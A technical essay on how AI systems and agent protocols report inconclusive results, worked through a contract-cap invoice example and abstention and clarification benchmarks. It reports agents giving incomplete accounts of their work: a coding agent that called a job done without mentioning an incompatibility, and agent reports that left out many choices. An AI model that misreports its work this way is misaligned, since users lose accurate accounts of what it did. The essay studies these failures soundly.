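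Even a labelled refusal is easy to overlook. The API lists a refused request in a batch as "succeeded" because the request itself ran normally. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, a refused turn can have the stop reason "end_turn", so developers have to check a second field.

Developers can work around the lack of an inconclusive status by giving the model a tool for reporting inconclusive results. The tool might be called "report_unresolved" and require the name of the missing item. If the model calls it, the reply ends with the status "tool_use" and the program receives the item's name in a separate field. This works only if the model calls the tool instead of writing an ordinary reply.

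### OpenAI's statuses and refusal field

OpenAI's *Class ResponseStatus* lists six statuses for an API response: completed, failed, in progress, cancelled, queued and incomplete. The API reference gives four reasons for marking a response incomplete: it reached a length limit, it reached a limit on messages, a content filter stopped it, or new instructions interrupted it. "Incomplete" therefore describes text that stopped early. A full sentence saying that page 7 is missing would presumably count as completed, while an invented cap would count as incomplete if it ran out of space halfway through.

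OpenAI separates refusals at another level, by marking each part of a message as either text or a refusal, so a program can tell them apart without interpreting the words. This matters most when a developer uses Structured Outputs, a feature that makes the model's reply fit a form the developer has defined. A refusal may not fit that form, so OpenAI added a separate refusal field that programs can check, as described in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*.

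Developers have not always found the field reliable. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, reports that the field stayed empty when the model had refused. The discussion includes tests on a model from 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models.

The refusal field covers safety refusals, but a developer can add an inconclusive status to the form. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* explains that the feature prevents the model from omitting a required field or inventing a value outside the permitted list. It can't ensure that the model chooses the right value. If the form permits "answered" and "inconclusive", both are valid entries for a request that is missing page 7.

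### When one agent delegates to another

A status matters more when another company's agent reads it. Agent2Agent, or A2A, is a protocol that Google released in 2025 for agents that delegate work to each other. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque. The caller can see the task, the states it passes through, the messages about it and its output, but not the other agent's tools, memory or plans.

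The states below come from Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*. A ninth value, "unspecified", is mostly a placeholder.

| State | Meaning | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The agent has received the task | Active |
| Working | The agent is processing it | Active |
| Input required | The agent needs something more from the user | Interrupted |
| Auth required | The agent needs a login or other credentials | Interrupted |
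| Completed | The task finished successfully | Final |
| Failed | The task finished with an error | Final |
| Canceled | The task stopped before completion | Final |
| Rejected | The agent decided it can't or won't do the task | Final |

A caller can resume an interrupted task by supplying what is missing, but sending another message to a final task produces an error. The original invoice request fits "input required" well because the clerk can reload page 7 and the agent can continue with the invoice and payment records it already has. If the agent reported "failed" instead, the clerk would have to start a new task.

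"Rejected" is less useful because it covers both inability and unwillingness. An agent may return "rejected" because it can't read the contract's file format or because its rules forbid the request. The clerk could convert the file in the first case, but can't tell from the state which case applies.

The case is harder when the agent searches and still can't determine the answer. Suppose page 7 loads but gives the cap only as "as agreed by letter". The agent searches the whole archive without finding the letter, and nobody is known to have a copy. "Input required" would suggest that the caller can supply the letter. "Failed" would suggest an error, although every search worked. "Rejected" would suggest the agent turned the task down, although it did all the work it could.

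"Completed" is probably the best of these, but a caller could easily take it to mean that the invoice is within the cap, because a single state has to describe both how the work ended and what it established. An SMT solver that returns "unknown" has run successfully, and its result is a separate piece of information. A2A could handle the lost letter the same way, with "completed" as the task's state and "inconclusive" as the status of the answer inside it.

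An earlier version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, 0.2.1, had an "unknown" state, but not for inconclusive results. It applied when the state of the task itself could not be determined, for example because the task's ID was invalid or had expired.

Agents can also skip the task states. For a quick request, an A2A agent may send a plain message without creating a task, and Ghumare advises developers to treat such a message as a complete answer. If an agent sent "page 7 did not load" this way, the caller would have no sign that the question was still open.

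### When a tool needs more information

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to tools and data. Developers download its main software kits almost half a billion times a month, according to the announcement of its July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes two kinds of error in MCP. A protocol error means that the request itself has a problem, such as naming a tool that doesn't exist. A tool execution error comes from the tool, for example because a date is in the wrong format or an outside service has failed. It carries an "isError" marker and a message that the model can use to correct its request.

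The software between the tool and the model should pass tool execution errors to the model, but it may withhold protocol errors. According to Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, the model never sees protocol errors in the project's TypeScript kit. A model can only report a cause it has seen, so the kind of error an archive tool returns for page 7 may determine whether the clerk learns about the page. In an earlier proposal, Model Context Protocol argued for classifying invalid inputs as tool execution errors because tasks were failing even though the model could have corrected its mistake if it had received the message.

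The July version also lets a tool report that it needs more input. It requires every result to carry a type, either "complete" or "input_required", according to its list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If the clerk asks about a supplier with two contracts, for example, the archive tool returns "input_required" with a short form for choosing the contract. The clerk's software shows the form, then resends the original request with the answer attached.

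Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* says that if the clerk leaves out something necessary, the tool should ask again rather than return an error. Few current interfaces separate missing input from a fault this clearly. The tool can also send its unfinished work as a string of data, which the clerk's software returns unchanged with the answer. The string should expire after a short time, and the tool rejects it after that.

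The name of the type is slightly misleading, though, because a tool may return "input_required" with only that string and no request for input. The software can then try again without any input, but a program that reads only the type might ask the clerk for information that nobody needs.

"Complete" is also limited because it describes only the tool call. An archive search that finds no letter is complete and has no error. The model still has to recognize that the clerk's question is unresolved, and nothing in the result type requires it to report this.

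### How distinctions get lost

A state can be lost when software passes it from one interface to another. Corti, a health care AI company, offers its agents through two kinds of A2A connection. The JSON-RPC connection keeps all the states, but according to Corti's *Task lifecycle*, the REST connection reports both "rejected" and "auth required" as "failed", with an explanation in the status message.

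On the REST connection, a task that only needs a login looks like one that ended in an error. A person can read the explanation and log in, but a program has to interpret the wording, which a status was supposed to make unnecessary. The change also seems to conflict with A2A's own rules because, as Ghumare notes, the protocol requires its different connections to work equivalently.

The same state can mean different things at different companies. Corti, for example, uses "rejected" when a customer has too few credits or has set up an agent incorrectly. A program that treated every rejection as a policy refusal would stop when the customer only needed to buy more credits.

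AG2, a framework for building agents, preserves more of the information. It turns several A2A states into exceptions, which interrupt the program unless the developer writes code to handle them. AG2's *Advanced* places the exception for "auth required" in a group called "A2ATaskTerminalError", although it notes that the state is an interruption and not a final state. A developer who handles the specific exception can supply the login and retry, but one who handles the whole group the same way will treat the task as finished.

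Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* describes how the protocol's Ruby SDK presents a tool's request for input to the developer as an "InputRequiredError", although the tool is working correctly. The exception contains the questions and everything needed to continue.

Exceptions have an advantage over status fields when a developer forgets to handle an inconclusive output. An unhandled exception stops the program, which wastes time but leaves the invoice unpaid. If the developer uses a status field and forgets to check it, the program may treat the text as an answer and release the money, which could be a wrong payment.

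### A minimal record

The interfaces above have most of the parts of an inconclusive status, but none of them combines these parts in a standard form. A record with six fields would be enough for most programs. Here it is for the missing page and for a conflict between page 7 and an amendment:

| Field | Page 7 did not load | Page 7 and an amendment disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
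| Cause | Missing input | Conflicting evidence |
| Missing item | Page 7 of the contract, which states the cap | A decision on which document governs |
| Who can supply it | The clerk | The contract manager |
| What was tried | Loaded the file twice; searched the other pages for the amount | Looked for a date on both documents |
| Expiry | 5 p.m. today | 5 p.m. today |

The payment program reads the status and holds the money in both cases. The status needs only four values: answered, inconclusive, refused and failed. The list of causes can be longer, including ambiguous requests, checks that are still running and exhausted effort. A program that doesn't recognise a cause can still act safely on the status.

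The record has to describe the missing item specifically enough for someone to find it. An entry like "more context" would make the record as vague as a hedge. Listing what the assistant has tried prevents another program from loading the same broken file a third time. It also helps the clerk judge whether the assistant gave up too soon, for example without looking at the amendments.

The expiry is the time when the program should stop waiting and pass the request to a person. In this example, the supplier charges a late fee if the payment doesn't go out today. Without an expiry, a request can wait forever. When an A2A agent asks for input, for instance, AG2's software waits indefinitely for the reply unless the developer sets a limit.

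The assistant can give a partial answer along with the record. For example, it can write that the invoice is within the cap if the cap is at least $48,200, and attach the record for the payment program to read.

Developers can use a separate status record without changing any protocol. A2A messages can carry structured data, MCP tools can define the fields they return, and OpenAI's Structured Outputs can require the record in every reply. Companies would still have to agree on what the values mean, and Corti's use of "rejected" suggests that will be difficult.

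### When the label is wrong

A model that invents a cap will probably also label its reply "answered". The status field can't correct this, because the label comes from the same model that failed to detect the missing information. The field may even let more errors through if a developer trusts the label and removes a check that would have caught them.

The answer to this objection depends on where each value comes from. The software that loaded the contract can record that page 7 failed, whatever the model writes. But that software can't determine whether page 7 matters to the clerk's question or whether the clerk's wording is ambiguous, so the model usually has to judge both questions. If a workflow checks for the necessary documents before the model answers, it can set more of the values itself.

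The broad status is also likely to be more reliable than the cause. On *RefusalBench*, GPT-4o was much better at withholding unsupported answers than at identifying why they were unsupported. A payment program that held payment whenever the model withheld an answer would have stopped nearly all the unsupported payments, along with many supported ones. A program that used the model's reason to decide whom to notify would have contacted the wrong person in almost half the cases. Newer models may do better, but it still seems sensible to use the status to decide whether to pay and the cause only to suggest a next step.

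### When the label is one more guess

Requiring a cause can also create the same problem as requiring a value. A model that can't recall a supplier's founding date may be unable to determine whether the gap is in its memory or in the question. If the form requires a cause, the model will pick one anyway, so the form should accept "cause not known".

A badly designed reward for labelled abstentions could make a model guess more often than it would if no label were required. Under the scoring rule that gives 0.75 points for abstaining, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Suppose the developer wants more informative abstentions and gives the 0.75 points only if the model also names the right cause, which it manages 54% of the time. Abstaining is then worth 0.75 × 0.54, or about 0.41 points on average, so the model does better by answering whenever its chance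 of being right is above 41%.

Rewarding the decision to abstain separately from the stated cause avoids this. If any correct decision to abstain earns 0.7 points and the right cause earns another 0.1, abstaining is still worth about 0.75 points, as before. But the developer then has to know the right cause for every training question and adjust the points as the model gets better at naming it.

One advantage of a label over "I don't know" is that someone can check it. If the record lists page 7 as missing, ordinary software can count the pages to confirm or reject the report. Over a few months, a company could learn which reported causes are reliable and let programs act only on those.

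### More states, more code

Every new state is another case for developers to handle, and they often fail to handle it. Codd's distinction between two kinds of missing value is a discouraging example. It led to a logic with four truth values instead of the usual two, and SQL never adopted it.

New values can also cause problems in existing programs. Anthropic's sample code for handling stop reasons has branches for five of the values and returns the text of the reply in every other case. If Anthropic added an "inconclusive" stop reason, a program copied from that sample would pass along "page 7 did not load" as a normal reply. OpenAI's Java kit at least flags a status that is newer than the kit, and so does the kit from OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models. The developer still has to decide what the program does with the flag.

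The safest arrangement needs only two branches. The program releases the payment if the status is "answered" and its other checks pass, and sends everything else to a person, including any status it doesn't recognise. A company that handles twenty invoices a week may never need more, since the clerk can read the explanation and decide what to do. If the company handles twenty thousand, it can start by adding a branch for the most common reason invoices reach a clerk, perhaps by having the program request missing pages automatically, and add another only when it would save the clerks enough time to justify the work.

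## The case for checking requirements before answering

A status such as "answered" or "inconclusive" is only as reliable as the method used to set it. One proposal is to base it on explicit checks instead of the model's confidence. Before answering, the system lists its requirements, which are the facts, documents, permissions and tool results it needs to avoid guessing, and looks for each one. It answers only if none of the items still missing could change the result.

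A confidence figure covers the whole answer, while a list of requirements has a separate line for each item the answer needs. If one of those items is a spending cap, its line stays blank until the system finds the amount.

Jülich (2026) defends the strictest version of this view in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, arguing that in high-stakes domains an AI system may assert or deny a claim only with a certificate that the public can inspect and challenge, such as cited records and a calculation that others can audit. Otherwise it must return "Undetermined", however confident it is. Jülich also gives a logical argument for this third value. A system that always answered yes or no with a sound certificate would be a method for deciding every question in its scope. Where no such method exists, a system limited to yes and no must give some answers without a sound certificate.

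### The workflow and a worked invoice

The workflow has seven steps:

1. Restate the question so that it has a definite answer.
2. List what the answer depends on.
3. Mark each item as met, missing or conflicting, and record the source.
4. Fetch whatever the system can reach.
5. Ask the user for anything that only the user has.
6. Test whether the remaining gaps could change the answer.
7. Answer, or report what is missing.

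It makes sense to test the gaps before asking as well, so that the user gets questions only about things that matter.

Suppose the clerk asks whether a British supplier's new invoice would break its spending cap, and this time the whole contract loads. Restated, the question is whether this invoice and the payments already counted this year add up to more than the yearly cap. The assistant's list looks like this:

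| Requirement | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cap | Met: £50,000 | Contract, page 7 |
| Amount already counted | Met: £43,200 | Payment ledger |
| Invoice amount | Met: £7,100, including 20% VAT | Invoice |
| Whether VAT counts towards the cap | Missing | No rule in the contract or its amendments |
| Invoice date | Missing | Blank on the invoice |

VAT is a sales tax, and without it the invoice comes to £7,100 ÷ 1.2, or £5,916.67. The assistant can now work out the answer both ways:

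| VAT rule | Total for the year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VAT counts | £50,300.00 | £300.00 over the cap |
| VAT does not count | £49,116.67 | £883.33 under the cap |

The answer therefore depends on the VAT rule. The date could matter because the cap is yearly, but the invoice is for work done in June and it arrived in July. If the contract year runs from January to December, every plausible date falls in the same year, and there is no reason to ask the clerk for the date.

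The clerk only needs to know whether VAT counts towards the cap to tell whether the new invoice fits. The ledger may also leave unclear whether the £43,200 includes VAT, but this apparent third gap doesn't change the answer. If VAT counts towards the cap, the earlier payments come to at least £43,200, so the new invoice breaks the cap. If VAT doesn't count, they come to at most £43,200, so the invoice fits. Whether the ledger figure includes VAT would matter if the clerk wanted to know how much of the cap was left.

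The assistant can then report: "This is not settled yet. The total is £50,300 if VAT counts towards the £50,000 cap and £49,116.67 if it does not. The contract has no rule on this, so the contract manager needs to decide."

Gaps can also interact, so testing them one at a time may not be enough. If VAT counts towards the cap, a £6,000 invoice would bring the total to £49,200, provided the ledger already includes VAT. If the ledger leaves it out, adding 20% brings the earlier payments alone to £51,840, which is over the cap. The invoice fits in every other combination, so the assistant could settle the question by learning either that VAT doesn't count or that the ledger includes it. Checking the ledger is probably quicker than finding the contract manager.

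### Finding the fact that matters

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests the choice of question against definite right answers. Each problem consists of variables, the values each can take, the constraints linking them, the values already known, and a target variable to solve for. A problem is underspecified if the known values and constraints don't determine the target. A set of variables is "sufficient" if knowing them would determine the target, and the best question asks for the smallest such set. For the £7,100 invoice, the target is whether the total exceeds the cap, and the VAT rule alone is a sufficient set.

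Each underspecified problem in the benchmark is missing just one fact, and the model chooses which question to ask from a list. The problems cover school mathematics, logical rules about an imaginary person, and plans for stacking blocks. The table shows two of the strongest models tested, from 2024 and early 2025, and a conventional search program that searches up to ten steps deep.

| Problem | o1-preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Search program |
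|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in words | 91.3% | 84.7% | 100% |
| Mathematics in equations | 98.0% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Logic | 49.9% | 37.4% | 99.8% |
| Planning | 42.3% | 47.3% | 93.9% |

Models that could solve a complete problem couldn't always identify what was missing from an incomplete version. When the test was limited to problems whose complete version Gemini could solve, its score rose to 53.8% on planning and stayed at 37.4% on logic. Some planning problems also contained unknown facts that didn't affect the shortest plan, so the correct answer was that no question was needed.

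Newer models would probably do much better, but the search program's scores suggest a division of labour that doesn't depend on better models. A model can turn the contract into variables and rules, and ordinary software can then test which missing facts would change the answer, though its results will be no more reliable than those rules.

Coding tools can run a similar test by trying out both answers. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that asks the user a question only if it finds that the answer would change what the program does. The tool drafts many questions, each with two plausible answers, then drops those that are irrelevant and those that the request already answers. To drop a question as already answered, it must cite the text that answers it. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other, then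 runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question if the two groups' majority results differ on at least one input. Using three programs per answer makes a bug in one program less likely to look like a real difference.

The researchers tested this on 419 programming tasks with details missing and 80 complete ones, with a limit of five questions per task. These are averages across four models:

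| Method | Share of questions asked that were needed | Share of needed questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides when to ask | 41.6% | 19.3% |
| Questions drawn from disagreement among sample programs | 16.6% | 28.3% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% |

CONTRA asked about twice as many of the needed questions as a model left to its own judgment, but it still missed most of them. The test runs also filter out some good questions, because a few trial inputs can fail to reveal a difference that matters to the user. Without the test runs, GPT-5-mini asked 38.9% of the needed questions instead of 34.6%, but the share of its questions that were needed fell from 36.2% to 28.0%. Better questions raised the share of correct final programs only slightly, from 62.5% to 64.6% with GPT-5.5.

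### Do the documents contain the answer?

When an assistant answers from documents, it needs to check whether they contain enough information. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of documents as sufficient if it supports a plausible, definite answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

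This definition doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so software can apply it before the model replies. It also means that a document can be sufficient but wrong, such as an old contract with last year's cap.

People labeled 115 pairs of questions and documents by whether the documents contained enough information to answer the question. Many pairs included closely related but insufficient material. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the labels on 93% of the pairs (all but eight) when given one worked example, and on 87% without it.

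A separate check is useful because models tend to abstain less when they are given any documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% of questions without documents to 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 19%. Much of this drop is appropriate, since the documents often contained the answer. But when they didn't, the models gave many false answers.

The same study is good evidence against applying the check strictly. Leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even when the documents were insufficient, and a strict check would withhold all of those answers. Some were correct guesses on yes-or-no questions, and often the model could supply the answer or fill a small gap from its training data.

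Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency check with the model's stated confidence in a simple statistical formula that predicts which answers are false. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of one set of questions, the share of its answers that were correct was more than 5 percentage points higher with this formula than with confidence alone. Adding the check did not improve results for a smaller model on a harder set.

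Whether to combine the two or apply the check strictly seems to depend on what the model could have learned in training. A model may well have learned where a famous person was born, even if the documents omit it. It can't have learned the cap in a private contract, so a strict check loses nothing of value there.

A system can check individual claims as well as whole sets of documents. Levelbrook's *A False Signal Is Worse Than a Missed One* (2026), a post on an engineering blog, describes software that finds sales leads in public records. The model must attach an exact quotation to each claim, and a short program drops any claim whose quotation isn't in the source, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalization. For example, the program drops a budget of $9.9 million that appears nowhere in the document, even if the model reports a confidence of 0.98.

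On the invoice list, this would mean that the assistant can mark the cap as met only by quoting the sentence on page 7. The program confirms only that the sentence exists, so it would not catch a quote that fails to support the claim, such as one that sets a cap for a different service. The assistant can't quote a rule that isn't there, so for the VAT line it has to record which documents it searched.

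### Asking before acting

Some requirements exist only in the user's head, and recent experiments with coding agents show how much it can help to ask for them. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question another model, which played the client and had the full requirements. The agent passed a task only if the finished software passed every test.

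| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Questions during coding | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 26% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 13% | 71% |

Asking first helped a lot, but it recovered only part of what the agents lost by starting without the full requirements. By the time an agent decided to stop asking, the client had fully disclosed, on average, only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements across the nine models in the study. The agents could work out some of the rest from the project files.

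Agents did worse when they could keep asking questions while they coded. The researchers suggest that new answers arrived after the agents had built on their own assumptions, which they then confused with the new requirements.

An agent can also ask too early. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) mostly used gaps that become visible only after some investigation, such as the missing definition of "quick" in a database question about "quick pit stops". Claude Opus 4.6 asked about roughly 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only about 11% when it had just the task description. These results are compatible with those from *SWE-Clar*, because the agents there could read the project files before and between questions. It seems best for an agent to investigate first, then ask, then start the work.

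In the invoice example, this means reading the contract before asking the clerk about VAT. An assistant that asked the clerk first would probably ask for the cap, which is on page 7, and might never learn that the VAT rule was missing.

The user also has to be able to answer the system's questions. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) found that removing information from software bug reports cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Details of the error, such as the exact message, seemed to matter most, though the ranking was uncertain. Someone who reports a bug can usually copy an error message but can't describe the internal state of a cache.

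The researchers then trained a small model to ask questions that were both relevant and answerable. It asked an average of 3.0 questions per report, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5, and the agent that received the answers fixed about 37% of the bugs with either model. Asking more questions often didn't improve results, and sometimes made them worse by adding irrelevant material. The simulated users answered from the complete bug report, so real users may know less.

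Having the agent score the request takes less work. In a prompt from *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent rates how much the request leaves open from 0 to 1, separately from its confidence, and must ask for clarification if the rating reaches a set threshold. A rating of 0.5 means the agent would be guessing at a preference the user probably has but didn't state. Keeping the two ratings separate distinguishes an unclear request from a difficult one. But this method again relies on a threshold, and a rating of 0.5 doesn't identify what is missing.

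Agents already ask questions fairly often in everyday use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers about 500,000 sessions with its coding agent Claude Code, reports that the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to a summary by the software company Cosmic, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%.

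These figures suggest that the agent asks more when there is more to ask about, but not that it asks the right questions. Anthropic cautions that some questions may be unnecessary or badly timed, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the numbers. The agent stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Vague or incomplete requests accounted for 13%, and missing logins or other access for 12%.

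### When to stop looking

A system that fetches whatever information it can needs a rule for when to give up. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested this with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Of the unanswerable ones, some were about the future, some had false premises, such as how many eggs tigers lay, and some lacked context, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", where "Georgia" could mean the country or the US state.

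Across nine models, access to a search tool raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered the rate of correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. The researchers then varied how many searches o4-mini could make, from none to 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and levelled off at about seven. Its abstention on unanswerable questions kept getting worse and its costs kept rising.

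Searching does harm when a question is unanswerable because it nearly always returns something. Documents mostly record what people know, and few indicate that a question has no answer. Only 13% to 22% of the documents that the models retrieved for unanswerable questions did so. Six models abstained about 90% of the time or more when every retrieved document indicated that the question had no answer, but less than 20% of the time when none did.

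When six models had to assess whether a question was answerable before answering it, their average rate of correct abstentions rose from 50.2% to 61.5%, while their average rate of correct answers fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. That is a good trade-off in most settings, though the models still answered more than a third of the questions they should have declined.

With a list of requirements, the system can follow a more specific stopping rule. For each missing item, it decides which sources could contain it and stops once it has searched them. The VAT rule could be in the contract, in an amendment or in letters to the supplier. If it isn't in any of these, the system should ask the contract manager. A web search would return only general information about VAT, and the system might then apply a rule that the two companies never agreed to. No source could contain the answer to a question about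 an election in 2075, so the system shouldn't search for it.

### Legal questions

Many requests in legal work can't be answered as they stand. Carta, whose legal business uses AI to review contracts, gives the example of "check compliance exposure", an instruction that doesn't specify a jurisdiction, regulation or type of transaction. The system should ask for these details, because any documents it retrieves without them will reflect its own guess about what the user meant.

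A request to check a new investor's identity documents, sanctions and licensing is complete, though it can look vague because it covers several topics. It needs a longer list of requirements and a separate search for each topic. A system that asked the user to pick one topic would leave part of the job undone.

Sometimes the request is clear but the law supports no single conclusion. *When AI Should Refuse to Decide*, by Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga, gives an example involving three overlapping treaties on biodiversity. Researchers collect marine organisms for their genetic material, partly in a coastal state's waters and partly on the high seas, using an Indigenous community's traditional knowledge. They publish the genetic data, and a company later uses it to develop a product. The legal question is who is owed a share of the benefits.

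They propose that a system give one of three kinds of output, depending on the part of the question:

- **A definite answer.** The high-seas treaty clearly requires notice to a central registry before collection.
- **Competing obligations.** One treaty requires sharing benefits with the community, but its territorial scope excludes traditional knowledge about organisms from the high seas. The high-seas treaty leaves open how its own rules on sharing benefits relate to that requirement. The system should set out both positions and mark the question as contested.
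- **A warning that the search may be incomplete.** In an earlier experiment with 15 legal questions, the best model found only 53% of the relevant provisions.

Nanda and colleagues argue that a better model would not remove the conflict between the treaties, because the conflict is in the law itself. A person with the authority to interpret the treaties has to choose. This resembles the invoice case, where the contract has no rule on VAT and the manager has to decide, except that the parties to a treaty may dispute who has the authority to decide.

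Lawyers also disagree about which questions are contested, so a system could misclassify them. It could mark a settled point as open and give a weak argument too much credit, or mark an open point as settled and hide the fact that it chose one of several defensible answers. Nanda and colleagues illustrate their three outputs with an example but don't test whether a system can choose reliably among them.

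Their suggestion for detecting incomplete searches is easier to automate. Treaty articles often refer to other articles, so software can check whether the system also retrieved those. The same check would catch a missing contract schedule without relying on the model's judgment.

### Items that never make the list

The workflow's weakest point is the list of requirements. If the model leaves VAT off the list, every item on it is met. The model then adds £7,100 to £43,200, reports that the invoice breaks the cap, and supports each figure with an accurate quotation. The quotations give the clerk more reason to trust this answer than a bare guess, although it still depends on an unchecked assumption about VAT.

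Fang and colleagues roughly measured how often this happens. They gave Claude Code 40 small programming tasks and collected the choices it had made that the user might want to review. One list came from the agent's own report. A second model made another list from the request and the finished code, without seeing the report. Together the lists contained 262 choices, 57 of which appeared on both. The agent's report omitted 116 (44%), and the second model's list omitted 89. Some of these choices were probably trivial, but the small overlap suggests that a single list is far from complete, and that even two may miss a good deal.

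In a demonstration by the same team, the agent added support for a compression format to a software library and reported that the work was done. It didn't mention that the new feature wouldn't work with an older version of another component, which the library still accepted. Nobody had specified whether to require the newer version.

People can write the list of requirements themselves when the work repeats. An accounts department checks the same things on every invoice: the cap, the amount already counted, the treatment of VAT, the currency and who must approve the invoice. An experienced clerk can write these down once, and the model then only has to fill in the list. When an omission causes a mistake, the department adds a line that applies to every later invoice. A prewritten list won't work for requests that nobody anticipated, which are a large part of what people ask a general assistant.

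A longer list can also produce false inconclusives, because each extra line is another chance to find something "missing". An assistant that treats the blank date as a requirement, for example, would hold up a payment unnecessarily. Testing whether a gap could change the answer prevents this.

### When the checks are worth it

Checks take time and money. In the compression example, the agent wrote the code in 40 seconds and spent another 90 reporting on its choices, which raised the total cost from $0.47 to $0.70. The added time and cost are small for a change that thousands of people will use, but 90 seconds is a long wait for someone fixing a typo.

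Unnecessary questions also take the user's time. On 80 programming tasks that were already complete, OpenHands, another coding agent, asked at least one question in 32.5% of cases, compared with 5% for both CONTRA and Claude Code running on the same model. A user who gets a pointless question on about a third of tasks may start approving whatever the agent suggests, even when the question is useful.

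A simple comparison shows when a question is worthwhile. Suppose the assistant's best guess has probability *p* of being right, a mistake costs *L*, and asking costs *c*. If the reply would settle the matter, asking is cheaper when:

*c* < (1 − *p*) × *L*

If a wrong guess would cost £1,000, a guess that is 60% likely to be right costs £400 on average. Asking takes only £5 of the contract manager's time, so the assistant should ask. If the clerk only wants a draft email, and a wrong guess would mean a minute of rewriting, the assistant should write the draft and mention its assumption.

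Reversibility lowers *L*. If the company can recall a mistaken payment the next day for a £20 fee, guessing costs £8 on average, and asking is barely worth it. If the money can't be recovered, *L* includes the whole payment.

The formula still depends on the assistant's confidence, *p*, but as with rewards for abstaining, the estimate only has to fall on the right side of a threshold. If £1,000 is at stake and asking a question costs £5, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 99.5% sure, so the decision is the same whether the true figure is 60% or 90%.

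Few actions by today's agents seem irreversible enough to need the full workflow. Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million actions that agents took through its API, and irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared to make up only 0.8%. Some reversible actions are expensive to undo, so a company would also want to use the full workflow for those above a certain value. For everything else, automatic checks for missing pages and blank fields are probably enough.

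## Can models tell when they lack what they need?

Stated confidence, rewards for abstaining, status fields and lists of requirements all depend on the model detecting that something is missing. If the answer requires a VAT rule that nobody wrote down and the model doesn't detect the gap, its confidence will be too high, its status will be "answered", and its list of requirements will omit the rule.

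Researchers test this ability by removing or falsifying part of a question and counting how often the model abstains. Abstention rates range from almost 0% to almost 100%, depending on what is missing, how developers trained the model, and what the researchers count as abstaining.

### Six kinds of unanswerable question

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta, 2025) is the broadest of these tests. It combines 20 datasets and mixes more than 35,000 unanswerable questions with answerable ones.

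| Kind | Why a direct answer would be wrong |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows, as with future events and unsolved problems |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue, such as leopards with wings |
| Stale | The answer has changed since the model's training data ended |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal viewpoint |
| Underspecified context | The material lacks a necessary fact |
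| Underspecified intent | The user's meaning is unclear, for example which country they mean |

The researchers made some of the questions unanswerable by deleting information. They deleted everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems with known answers, and all the information about the patient in a medical set. A second language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and the main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstained.

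The models included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. They abstained almost every time on one set of questions about things nobody can know, and almost never on the medical questions without a patient. The medical set is closer to the clerk's missing page, because the questions look normal and only the facts needed to answer them are missing. Larger models were hardly better, with almost no difference between Meta's Llama models at 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. GPT-5's later score of 53% suggests that the test stayed hard for at least another generation of models.

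More knowledge can even make a model less likely to abstain when it should. On questions whose answers had changed since training, the more accurate models tended to abstain less, probably because they had learned the old answers well and had little to indicate that those answers were out of date.

### How reasoning training reduced abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, even though writing out their working before answering should give them more chances to notice a gap. The pairs were a version of DeepSeek R1 with Llama 3.3, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, where their accuracy on answerable questions had improved, and they often invented the missing facts.

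Giving s1.1 more room to reason improved its accuracy but didn't make it abstain more often. As the limit rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens (words or word fragments), its abstention rate stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. Results for o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed.

The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, published a copy after each stage of training, so it is possible to see roughly where abstention gets worse. Training on example replies and on people's preferences improved abstention for most kinds of question. The final stage, which rewards correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, reduced it. The exception was questions with missing context, where abstention had already dropped sharply during training on example replies. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that those examples included too few such questions.

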